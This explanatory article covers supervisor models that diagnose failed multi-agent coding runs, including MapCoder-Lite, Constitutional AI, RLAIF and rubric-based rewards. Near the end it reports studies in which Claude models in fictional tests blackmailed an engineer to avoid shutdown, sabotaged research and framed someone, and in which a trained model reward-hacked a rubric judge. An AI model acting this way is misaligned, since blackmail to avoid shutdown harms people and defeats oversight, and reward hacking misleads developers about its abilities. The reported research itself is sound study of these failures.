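# Supervisor models that assign blame and write feedback in place of human annotators

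## What human work is a supervisor model meant to replace?

A supervisor model is a large language model that reads the record of a failed job, decides which of several other models caused the failure, and writes that model a correction. Developers use supervisors to produce training data. Most of the published work dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide a task among themselves. When such a system fails, someone has to find out where it went wrong before anyone can improve it. Until recently, a person did this by reading through a long log file, which could take hours.

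In this literature, an agent is a language model with one role in a larger system. Developers give the model memory, planning and access to tools so that it can act, observe the result and act again, according to *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026). In a pipeline, the agents work in a fixed order, and each receives the earlier agents' output. MapCoder, a system for competitive programming problems, has four agents. A retrieval agent recalls a suitable algorithm, a planning agent turns it into a step-by-step plan, a coding agent writes the program, and a debugging agent tests and patches it. In *MapCoder-Lite*, Lee, Cho and Choi (2025) ran MapCoder on 165 contest problems and counted 3,095 calls to the underlying model, or about 19 per problem. A trajectory is the full record of one run: the task, each agent's output, any tool results and the outcome.

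Splitting the work lets each agent specialise, but it also lets errors spread. A made-up fact or a wrong tool call early in the run becomes the next agent's input, and Qi and colleagues point out that by the end, the later damage can hide the original mistake. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found failure rates between 41 and 87 percent. The best of five models completed 48 percent of its own benchmark, a set of escape-room tasks made of linked puzzles.

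### How developers train an agent

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect inputs paired with good outputs and adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until it tends to produce similar outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, without needing an example answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses both answers that people write and their judgments of other answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on answers that human labelers had written. They then had labelers compare pairs of answers, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They used its predictions as the score for reinforcement learning.

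Models have since taken over much of the writing. In distillation, developers fine-tune a model on the outputs of a stronger one instead of on human answers. Nathan Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judges that distillation has largely replaced human-written example answers, because strong models now write better ones than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Human comparisons have kept more of their value, and the leading laboratories still treat them as a competitive advantage.

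Distillation trains a weaker system on a strong model's successful runs, which contain good plans and programs but don't show where the weaker system went wrong on the same problems. A developer who wants to fix that system's particular weaknesses still needs a diagnosis of its failures.

### Labels on results and labels on steps

A label is a judgement attached to a piece of training data, and its cost depends heavily on what is being judged. Final results are often cheap to label. For code, developers run unit tests, which give the program known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. For a mathematics problem, a script compares the answer with the answer key. Someone has to write the tests or the key once, but they can then be reused for any number of runs.

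Zhang (2026) observes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, that an agent's intermediate steps can rarely be checked on the spot, while a line of algebra often can. Whether a search query was good depends on what it returns, and whether the agent should have asked the user a question is partly a matter of taste. Lee and colleagues found that public code datasets contain no intermediate material suited to the separate roles in a pipeline, such as a plan for a planning agent to learn from. For artificial tasks, a program can sometimes supply the labels. Ma and colleagues built their escape rooms from small puzzles with known answers, so a program can label every action. Ordinary tasks are harder to divide this way, and labeling their steps normally requires a person.

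A small example shows why the easily obtained label is not enough. Suppose the task is to pay a given amount with as few coins as possible. The planning agent proposes repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits, and the coding agent implements this correctly. With coins of 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, the program fails the test because it pays 4 + 1 + 1, which is three coins, when 3 + 3 would have taken only two.

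Now suppose the planner had chosen a sound method, working out the best payment for every smaller amount first, but the coder had made a mistake in the loop. The test would fail again, with the same recorded result. In the first case the developer should train the planner, and in the second the coder. Penalising the coder for the first failure would discourage it from following its instructions correctly. Lee and colleagues describe this ambiguity in their pipeline, where it is often unclear whether the plan or the implementation caused the final code to fail, even if each looks plausible by itself.

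Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, which is the problem of dividing credit or blame for an outcome among the decisions that produced it. It is much older than language models. A program that learns chess only from wins and losses has the same difficulty, because a loss after sixty moves doesn't show which move was bad.

Common training methods handle the problem crudely. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, has a model attempt the same task several times. For each attempt the procedure computes

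advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of the group

and applies that one number to every token, or word fragment, in the attempt. Say a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two attempts out of four pass. The average is 0.5, so every token in a failed attempt receives −0.5. If a developer trained the coin pipeline on the whole run in this way, the faultless program would receive −0.5 along with the plan that doomed it.

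Such unfair penalties should average out over enough runs, because good code will also turn up in runs with good plans and earn a positive score there. But the longer each run is, the more runs developers would need to separate good actions from bad ones. Zhang accepts that a single score per attempt works reasonably well when the attempt is one response of a few thousand tokens. Agents' runs are far longer, often 10 to 100 turns or more and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, and one wrong tool call at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it.

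### What a diagnosis costs

Without a supervisor model, an expert can read the trajectory and assign blame. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports how long this took for Who&When, a dataset of 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were trying to answer real-world questions, many of which required work on the web. For each failure, an expert in AI agents named the agent responsible, the step at which it made the mistake, and the reason. The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, a total of 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure.

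Annotators spent time on more than reading the logs, the longest of which had 130 steps. If an agent had searched the web and not found the answer, the annotator had to go through the browser history and visit the pages to check whether the information was there at all. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the annotator had to decide which mistake was the serious one.

Even so, the experts were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this in three rounds. The experts first divided the logs among themselves and flagged their doubtful cases. They then discussed those cases until everyone agreed, rather than settling them by majority vote, and finally checked each other's work. Their written instructions were to allow for "some subjectivity" and to pick one agent even where none had made an obvious mistake, so at least some of the labels may reflect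 the requirement to choose more than a clear error by that agent.

A later project suggests that the doubts were not limited to one team. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts, hired after interviews and a trial task, each read all 289 runs. For each step they considered faulty, they wrote down the reason and what the agent should ideally have done. A long run, of 33 steps on average, took each expert about 31 minutes, and a short one, of 8 steps, about 14. The total was 346 hours. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked and had no instructions about which strategy counted as correct, so one should expect less overlap than in a search for a single culprit. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a cause of failure, all three marked only 16.2 percent, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one.

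The wages are modest by industry standards. Annotators for *TRAIL* (Deshpande et al., 2025), another dataset of annotated agent runs, earned $12.66 per run, and each run took 30 to 40 minutes. At the pace of the Who&When experts, annotating 5,000 failed runs would take nearly 2,300 hours, more than a working year for one person. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $46,000, which a well-funded laboratory could pay once.

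Developers would have to pay for expert labels more than once, however, because labels on one model's failures go out of date when developers replace that model. Ma and colleagues found that each of the five models they tested had its own pattern of errors, and that stronger models did not simply make fewer errors of every kind. Training makes this worse because it also changes the model. After each round, the agents fail in new places, and the old diagnoses describe mistakes that they may no longer make, so a developer who wants to train on fresh failures needs the experts back every time.

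Zhang and colleagues tried giving the job to a model, but their best method named the right agent in only 53.5 percent of cases. Dataset builders have since divided the work between people and models in different ways. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experts still did the attribution themselves, first separately and then by discussing the uncertain cases together. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, too much for a person to read quickly unaided, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed where the error might be, and a person verified, moved or rejected each proposal. The same model drafted the labels in *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents with 1,794 runs and more than 63,000 steps. Two people then reviewed each failed run. Their agreement was high, at 0.78 to 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect,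 but both had started from the same draft, which probably raised their agreement.

*ReCast* (2026) requires the least human work. Three models from different companies each picked the step where a failed run went wrong, and the majority choice became the label. This method labeled 1,112 of the 1,496 failed runs, and people labeled the remaining 384, about a quarter.

All of these projects collected labels to study failures. The proposal for supervisor models is to use the diagnosis for training, and to have a stronger model make it instead of a person. The model reads the failed run's whole trajectory, names the agent at fault and writes the correction. Given the first coin failure, it should name the planner, explain that taking the largest coin first goes wrong with coins of 1, 3 and 4, and tell the planner to work up from the smaller amounts instead.

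## How does a failed run become a training example?

MapCoder-Lite, the system from the coding study above, applies this proposal to programming contest problems. Lee and colleagues wanted to run all four MapCoder agents on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that fits on a single graphics card. Without training, the model solved 20 of 106 problems from the xCodeEval benchmark when it wrote each program in one step, but only 14 when it played all four roles in turn.

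### The four agents

*MapCoder* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2024) presents a pipeline designed to imitate how a human programmer works. The retrieval agent prompts the model to recall a few similar problems, rather than searching a database for them, and to write a solution and a plan for each. The agent then names the kind of algorithm that the new problem needs and writes a short tutorial on it.

The planning agent uses each recalled problem to write a separate plan for the new problem, and rates its confidence in every plan. The coding agent turns the highest-rated plan into a program, and the system runs that program on the sample tests, the few inputs and outputs printed with the problem statement. If a sample test fails, the debugging agent receives the program, the plan and the test report. On contest problems, it has three attempts to fix the program. If they all fail, the system moves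 on to the plan with the next-highest rating.

Dividing the work helps when the model is strong. GPT-4 solved 12.1 percent of the problems in CodeContests, another contest benchmark, when it answered directly, and 28.5 percent inside MapCoder. MapCoder used 19 calls and about 38,700 tokens per problem, compared with one call and 1,100 tokens for a direct answer. Islam and colleagues examined five failures on problems that called for dynamic programming (building a solution up from smaller cases) and found that the model sometimes tried a greedy method instead, as the planner did in the coin example.

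Small models can fail at the more basic task of formatting their output. Each agent must return its answer in a fixed layout of XML tags so that the software can extract the plan or algorithm and pass it to the next agent. One unclosed tag can end the run. Qwen2.5-7B broke the layout on 29 of the 106 xCodeEval problems and 59 of the 165 CodeContests problems. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the retrieval agent chose the wrong algorithm and also left a tag unclosed.

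### The correction loop

Lee and colleagues trained the retrieval and debugging agents mainly by distillation. Stronger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, played these roles, and the researchers kept their outputs from runs in which the final program passed. They used the supervisor to improve the data for the planning and coding agents. The procedure has five steps:

1. The 7B student attempts a problem that DeepSeek-V3 is able to solve.
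2. The system runs the student's program on the tests, and the program fails.
3. DeepSeek-V3, now acting as supervisor, reads the problem, the retrieved algorithm, the plan, the code and the test log. It names the agent at fault, gives its reasons and suggests a change.
4. The named agent tries again with the suggestion added to its input. If that agent is the planner, the coder must also write a new program, because nobody can run a plan.
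5. The system tests the new program. The researchers keep the run if the program passes every test and discard it otherwise.

The first step has this restriction because a supervisor that can't solve a problem will struggle to explain why another model's solution fails. It would probably give poor suggestions, and few of the repaired programs would pass. But the restriction also leaves the student without corrections on the hardest problems. *From Patches to Trajectories* makes the same criticism of training methods that filter a teacher's runs by their final result, since they produce no examples for problems the teacher fails to solve. Its own method, for software repair, uses a human developer's fix as privileged information, which is available when the training data is made but hidden from the student. Someone building contest data could do the same with a published solution.

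Before storing a repaired run, the researchers remove the supervisor's feedback. The input of a stored planning example consists of the new problem with its sample tests, one recalled problem with its plan, and the algorithm tutorial. The output is the corrected plan. The planner will have the same inputs in the finished system, which runs without the supervisor. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to write a good plan on its first attempt. If the input still contained the feedback, the model could lower its training error by copying from it and would learn much less about planning.

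Lee and colleagues put the cost of the API calls that produced the data at $20 to $30. At the figures used above for expert labels, 27 minutes per failure and $20 an hour, $30 would pay a person to diagnose only three failed runs.

### What the supervisor is told to do

The supervisor, DeepSeek-V3, receives the same instructions for every failed run. It is told that it is an "expert verifier" and that the final code failed the sample tests, and it is asked which parts were incorrect and how to improve them. The five items from the run follow the instructions, ending with the test log. The supervisor must fill in a form with three parts: the responsible agents, the reasons, and a suggestion addressed to each agent on the list. It can choose among the retrieval, planning and coding agents, but not the debugging agent, whose work has no field in the prompt.

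If an earlier agent's flawed output caused a later agent's mistake, the supervisor must blame the earlier agent. The prompt gives the example of code that fails because the plan was wrong, in which case planning is responsible. In the coin example, if the retrieval agent had described the task as one for a greedy algorithm and the planner had followed that advice, the supervisor would have to blame retrieval, two stages before the program that failed the test.

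The rule suits a pipeline in which each agent is supposed to trust the one before it. Without the rule, the supervisor might ask the coder to ignore a bad plan, and the stored example would teach the coder to disregard its instructions. But the rule depends on a judgement about causes, which DeepSeek-V3 makes by reading, without testing what happens when only the plan is changed.

The prompt and the paper's description of the method also differ on how many agents can be at fault. Lee and colleagues describe finding the responsible agent and rerunning it, but the form in their prompt allows "multiple entries". If the supervisor names both the planner and the coder, and the program passes after both try again, we can't tell which change was needed. The planner may have rewritten a plan that was already sound.

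### A worked example

Lee and colleagues print one of DeepSeek-V3's responses in full. The problem appears to be "Team Composition: Programmers and Mathematicians", from the contest site Codeforces. Given *a* programmers and *b* mathematicians, the program has to find the largest number of four-person teams that can be formed with at least one member from each group on every team.

The student's planner had assumed teams of three, with two members from one group and one from the other. It took the smaller group and divided by three, discarding any remainder:

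faulty plan: teams = min(*a*, *b*) // 3

DeepSeek-V3 blamed the planning agent, pointed out that the problem asks for four members, and supplied the right formula:

corrected plan: teams = min((*a* + *b*) // 4, *a*, *b*)

The first term is needed because each team uses four people, and the other two because each team needs at least one programmer and one mathematician. With five of each, the faulty plan gives min(5, 5) // 3 = 5 // 3 = 1 team. The corrected plan gives min(10 // 4, 5, 5) = min(2, 5, 5) = 2 teams, which is correct because ten people make two teams of four with two left over.

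Blaming the planner is convincing here, because a coder that faithfully implemented the faulty plan would have produced exactly this wrong answer. But the suggestion also contains the whole solution. The planner only has to write the formula out as steps, so the stored plan is close to one that DeepSeek-V3 could have written itself. In cases like this, correction by a supervisor is a form of distillation aimed at the problems and roles in which the student failed.

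A passing program is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor blamed the right agent. If DeepSeek-V3 had wrongly blamed the coder and given it the same formula, the coder could have ignored the plan, written a correct program and passed.

### What the tests let through

The rule in the fifth step is an execution filter, which runs the final program to decide whether to keep a training example. The student learns from the supervisor only through examples that pass this filter, so the filter's quality matters a great deal.

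A filter that runs only a few tests can miss faulty programs. In the team problem, a test with three programmers and three mathematicians would not expose the faulty plan, since 3 // 3 and 6 // 4 both equal 1. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, found that every model scored lower as the number of tests grew, including strong reasoning models such as o4-mini. The supervisor's prompt mentions only the sample tests. If the filter also used only those, it would accept more faulty programs than if it used all of a dataset's tests.

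The full test sets have gaps too, because contest sites usually keep their real tests secret and dataset builders have to generate substitutes. According to *CodeElo* (2025), the substitutes in widely used datasets are often weaker than the originals, which experts design to break plausible but wrong programs.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately tests judge programs, using 2,000 problems and programs already known to be right or wrong. On problems with a single expected output, the tests in the CodeContests dataset rejected 76 percent of the wrong programs, and those in a newer version rejected 86 percent. On problems that need a custom program to judge the answer, the CodeContests tests accepted only 85 percent of the correct programs, so a developer who filtered examples with them would throw away good ones.

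The share of bad examples in the stored data depends on how often the repairs work. Suppose the student produces 1,000 new programs after correction, of which 300 are right and 700 wrong. Tests as strict as those in CodeContests for single-output problems would accept about 297 of the right programs and 166 of the wrong ones, so more than a third of the stored programs would be faulty. The real share for a 7B model is probably lower, because Shi and colleagues measured contestants' programs, and a small model's mistakes are likely to be cruder and easier to catch.

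A model can write more tests, but it may get the expected answers wrong. Islam and colleagues traced 15 percent of an earlier system's failures on MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, to incorrect tests that the model had written. This is why MapCoder relies on the samples. Shi and colleagues instead ask the model only for inputs and get the expected outputs by running a solution known to be correct. When the inputs targeted the weaknesses of particular programs, their tests rejected 96 percent of wrong submissions. A small model they trained with these stronger tests by reinforcement learning did better on a separate benchmark than one trained with the ordinary tests.

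Even a perfect set of tests would check only the program, but the training data also contains algorithms and plans. Lee and colleagues print two training examples with errors that tests can miss. In one, the debugging agent must repair a program that puts a space before each capital letter, turning "helloWorld" into "hello World". The revised plan says to leave the first letter alone if it is a capital, but the code adds a space there too. The code still passes the sample tests because all their inputs begin with lowercase letters. In the other, the retrieval agent is told to recall three problems different from the one it was given, but the first one in the stored answer is the given problem, reworded and solved.

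Both examples involve agents that learned mainly by distillation, but the same weakness affects corrected plans. A coder can write a good program despite a bad plan, and the bad plan then goes into the training data as a success.

### One model, four adapters

Once the examples are ready, each agent has to learn its own role. Training four separate copies of the model would do this, but the four copies would need about 61 gigabytes of memory. Lee and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

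W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices, and only B and A change during training. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting used here, B is 4,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,000. Together they hold 256,000 numbers, or 1.6 percent as many.

Each role has its own adapter. When the pipeline moves from planning to coding, the system switches adapters and keeps the same underlying model. Memory use rose only from 15.26 to 15.64 gigabytes, and training needed a single A100 graphics card.

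When each role has its own adapter, the supervisor's verdict also determines which weights change. A corrected plan trains the planner's adapter but not the coder's. If all the roles shared one set of trainable weights, training meant for the planner could change how the model writes code.

### How much of the gain came from the supervisor?

The trained pipeline solved about twice as many xCodeEval problems as the untrained one. It also matched the untrained pipeline running on a model twice as large, though only on that benchmark.

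| Model in the four-agent pipeline | xCodeEval (106 problems) | APPS (150) | CodeContests (165) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 13.21% | 6.00% | 6.06% | 15.3 GB |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 28.30% | 8.00% | 13.33% | 15.6 GB |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 28.30% | 10.00% | 15.76% | 29.6 GB |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 33.02% | 13.33% | 18.18% | 65.6 GB |

The recipe also helped other models. Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model, solved 22.64 percent of the xCodeEval problems when it answered directly without extended reasoning. As an untrained team of three agents, without the debugger, it solved 3.77 percent, and training raised this to 30.19 percent. Llama 3.1 8B went from zero to 16.04 percent. Better reasoning in a single model evidently doesn't guarantee that it can work as a team of agents.

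These totals combine the effects of distillation, format repair, role-specific adapters and the supervisor's corrections. Lee and colleagues report one comparison that isolates the corrections. On xCodeEval, accuracy was 18.87 percent (20 problems) without the supervisor's data and 22.64 percent (24 problems) with it. The higher figure matches their score for the trained retrieval, planning and coding agents without debugging. The untrained agents solved 12 problems without debugging. If the comparison was also run without debugging, the supervisor's corrections account for 4 of the 12 additional problems and the rest of the training for 8. Adding the trained debugger raises the total from 24 to 30.

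A net gain of four problems is too small to show that the supervisor helped. In the best case, its data produced four gains and no losses, but if gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would still go the same way one time in eight. A larger test set or several training runs could settle whether the effect is real.

Format repair explains a good part of the rest. Training the retrieval agent alone, which needs no supervisor, raised the number of solved xCodeEval problems from 14 to 20 and cut format failures from 29 to 12. Adding the trained planner brought the total to 28 and removed the remaining format failures, so some of the planner's gain may have come from tidier output rather than better plans. The pattern is clearest on the simple tasks in MBPP, where training removed all 68 format failures and the system solved exactly 68 more tasks. On CodeContests, where correctly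 formatted answers still need a good algorithm, training removed 59 format failures but the system solved only 12 more problems.

Adding the trained coder to the trained retrieval and planning agents raised the number of problems solved without debugging from 18 to 24. But the total fell from 28 to 26, because the untrained debugger fixed only 2 programs instead of 10. Lee and colleagues suggest that the better code more often passed the sample tests while still containing errors, so the system never called the debugger. With a trained debugger, adding the trained coder raised the total from 29 to 30.

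None of these results shows whether DeepSeek-V3 blamed the right agents. Lee and colleagues did not check its judgments against human labels or any other standard. They also did not run a control in which a randomly chosen agent tries again. That control matters because retrying and filtering can produce usable data without any diagnosis. If one in five failed runs would pass after any agent tried again, 1,000 failures would yield 200 stored examples.

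A second control would send the supervisor's suggestion to a random agent instead of the one it blamed. If about as many runs then passed, the feedback would be useful because of the solution it contained, and identifying the agent at fault would have added few examples. The choice of agent could still affect what the examples teach, so a full test would also have to train a student on each set of examples and compare the results.

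## How does this differ from Constitutional AI and RLAIF?

Developers used models to criticise and grade training data several years before MapCoder-Lite. In Constitutional AI (2022), a model rewrites its own answers to follow a written principle. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a model picks the better of two answers, and its choices replace the human comparisons in RLHF. Both methods deal with one model answering one prompt, so neither has to identify which agent made a mistake.

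### Constitutional AI: revising the answers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it often went along with harmful requests. Their constitution was a list of 16 short principles, which they admit they chose in an ad hoc way.

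In the first phase, the model critiques and revises its own answers. The researchers give it a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and in their example the model recommends an app. They then ask it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replies that hacking into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against the hacking. The researchers store the original prompt with the revised answer and leave out the critique, just as MapCoder-Lite leaves out the supervisor's feedback.

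The model revised its answer to each prompt four times, each time following a randomly chosen principle. This produced about 731,000 revisions from 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on these revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

Nobody filtered the critiques for accuracy. When Bai and colleagues read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model, they found that it often made "inaccurate or overstated criticisms". In one example, about stealing from a grocery store, the fourth critique was that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the prompt doesn't mention children. The revised answers were still harmless. When the researchers asked for a revision without a critique, small models did worse, but large ones showed no noticeable difference.

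A bad critique did little damage in Constitutional AI because the instruction to remove harmful content already made clear what kind of change was needed. An instruction to fix a failed program gives much less guidance, since the program may have failed for many reasons.

### Constitutional AI: comparing the answers

The second phase works like RLHF, except that a model makes some of the comparisons. The model from the first phase writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then receives the conversation, a principle phrased as a question (such as which answer is less harmful), and the two answers, marked A and B. The researchers record the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to replying "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to 1. A pair such as 0.7 and 0.3 is called a soft label, as opposed to a hard label, which would record only that A won.

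The labels train a preference model, which is Anthropic's name for a reward model. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and the difference between two scores implies a probability that the first answer is better:

P(A better) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If the label gives A a probability of *p*, training minimises

loss = −*p* log σ(*r*_A − *r*_B) − (1 − *p*) log σ(*r*_B − *r*_A)

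The loss is lowest when the implied probability equals *p*, which happens when *r*_A − *r*_B = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The best gap between the scores is therefore 0.85 for a label of 0.7 and 4.6 for a label of 0.99. With a hard label of 1, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

This helps explain why overconfident labels caused trouble. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, the reasoning usually settled on one option, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Models trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by forcing these labels to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the target gap to 0.41.

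In Constitutional AI, the AI labels covered only harm. The preference model learned from 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful answer, so people labeled more than two fifths of its data. People also wrote the principles and gave the feedback used to train the initial helpful model.

Crowdworkers who chatted with the models found the constitutional ones less harmful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels, though, because they were collected under older instructions that probably rewarded evasive answers. The new instructions told workers to prefer an answer that engaged with the question if both were equally harmless. Too much training also made some constitutional models overly harsh, or led them to add stock reassurance to most answers, telling users that they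 were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### RLAIF: a direct comparison with human labels

Because *Constitutional AI* mixed human and AI labels, it did not show how the two compare. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this at Google on summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task they trained one small model with a reward model based on human preferences and another with a reward model based on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model. The labeler had no constitution, only a description of what makes a good summary or reply.

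To label a pair, the researchers give PaLM 2 Large the text and both candidates and prompt it to explain which is better. They add this explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Response=", and take the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token. These probabilities form a soft label, which they use to train the reward model with the same loss as above.

The order of the candidates affects the result. When the researchers swapped them, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position again in 18 percent of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56 percent, nearly always the second. The researchers therefore label each pair in both orders and average the results. If an answer gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.65. A labeler that favours one position ends up near 0.5, so the pair adds very little to the reward model's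 training.

With the best prompt, the labeler agreed with the human choice on 78 percent of summary pairs. Human annotators agree with each other on an estimated 73 to 77 percent, but the labeler's figure comes from pairs where the annotators had been confident, which are presumably easier. On dialogue, the best prompts reached 69 percent agreement for helpfulness and 72 percent for harmlessness.

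For the final test, people ranked the trained models' answers against those of a baseline that had only had supervised fine-tuning, except in the harmless dialogue task, where they marked each answer as harmless or harmful. Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of answers. Since the trained models wrote longer answers, which people tend to like, the researchers also estimated the results for answers of equal length.

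| Human judgment | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, at equal length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, at equal length | 61% | 61% |
| Reply rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| The same, at equal length | 91% | 78% |

People preferred the model trained with AI feedback over the one trained with human feedback 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful replies, neither of which differs significantly from a tie. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The comparisons are good evidence for tasks whose results a reader can judge from the page, but weaker evidence for code, which can look right and still fail.

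The labeler did not have to be stronger than the model being trained. When a labeler of the same size judged the summaries, people preferred the trained model to the baseline 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent with the large labeler. Diagnosing a failed program is probably harder for a supervisor than choosing between two summaries.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model. A reward model learns from answers written before reinforcement learning starts, and it becomes less reliable as the trained model's answers change. In direct RLAIF, the labeler instead rates every new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average rating weighted by probability:

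*s* = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the labeler gives a summary a 6 with probability 0.2, a 7 with 0.5 and an 8 with 0.3, then *s* is 7.1, which the researchers rescale to between −1 and 1. People preferred this version's summaries to those from ordinary RLAIF with a labeler of the same size 60 percent of the time, or 56 percent at equal length.

The 2026 review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. Any consistent difference between the two then becomes part of the training objective.

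### What Anthropic does now

Anthropic has used Constitutional AI on its Claude models since 2023 and has changed it a great deal. In January 2026 it replaced the list of separate principles with a document that explains the reasons behind them. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) say the document is 20,000 words long and discuss its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on technology law and policy. Claude uses the document to write training conversations, compose answers that fit its values, and rank possible answers, so it still does the work of both original phases. People still compare answers too, and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of crowd workers.

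*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such training carries over to new situations. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attributed this mostly to gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. The training had worked well enough for chat but did not carry over to cases where the model used tools and acted on its own.

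Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs across three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, in which the assistant always behaved well, lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

A much smaller dataset that resembled the tests less did even better. In its conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data cut the rate to about 1 percent, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. In the most important step of making the data, which derives from the 2022 revision phase, Claude reviewed each draft conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it. Without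 this step, the rate was 19 percent.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on close copies of the tests was less useful than the test scores suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack (get a high score without doing what the developers intended) if its training environments encouraged this. A constitution may help keep a coding agent from cheating on its tests, but it won't help the agent choose the right algorithm.

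### Replacing one rating with a checklist

Outside Anthropic, much recent work on AI feedback has turned to rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini read a reference answer and write between 7 and 20 criteria, each with a level of importance. During training, a judge model marks each criterion as met (*c* = 1) or not met (*c* = 0). With *w* as the weight of a criterion, the reward is

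reward = sum of (*w* × *c*) / sum of *w*

A second version, which did best overall, gives the judge the whole rubric and asks for one rating from 1 to 10. In an experiment on medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, a small model scored 23.9 percent after training on plain ratings and 32.0 percent when the judge had a rubric written without a reference answer. Rubrics based on reference answers raised the score to 35.9 percent, about the same as the 34.8 percent for rubrics written by people. This suggests that a model could write the criteria in place of people, as long as it had a good answer to work from.

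GPT-4o-mini assigned the training rewards and also graded the test answers in the main experiments, so part of the improvement may have come from learning what this judge would accept. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen. In that study, a small model was also trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and three much stronger models checked the criteria that the judge newly marked as met. On medical questions, all three rejected 39 percent of these at the start of training and 65 percent by the end. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The trained model's score on HealthBench rose for the first 200 steps and then fell back by a quarter of that gain, so the model learned something useful from the rewards before it began to exploit them.

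With a stronger judge, the share of rejected criteria stayed between 15 and 21 percent. But when strong models compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the ones from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate and less concise. *RubricArmor* (2026) points to a related weakness, which is that rubrics are usually fixed before training and so don't guard against ways a model may learn to exploit them.

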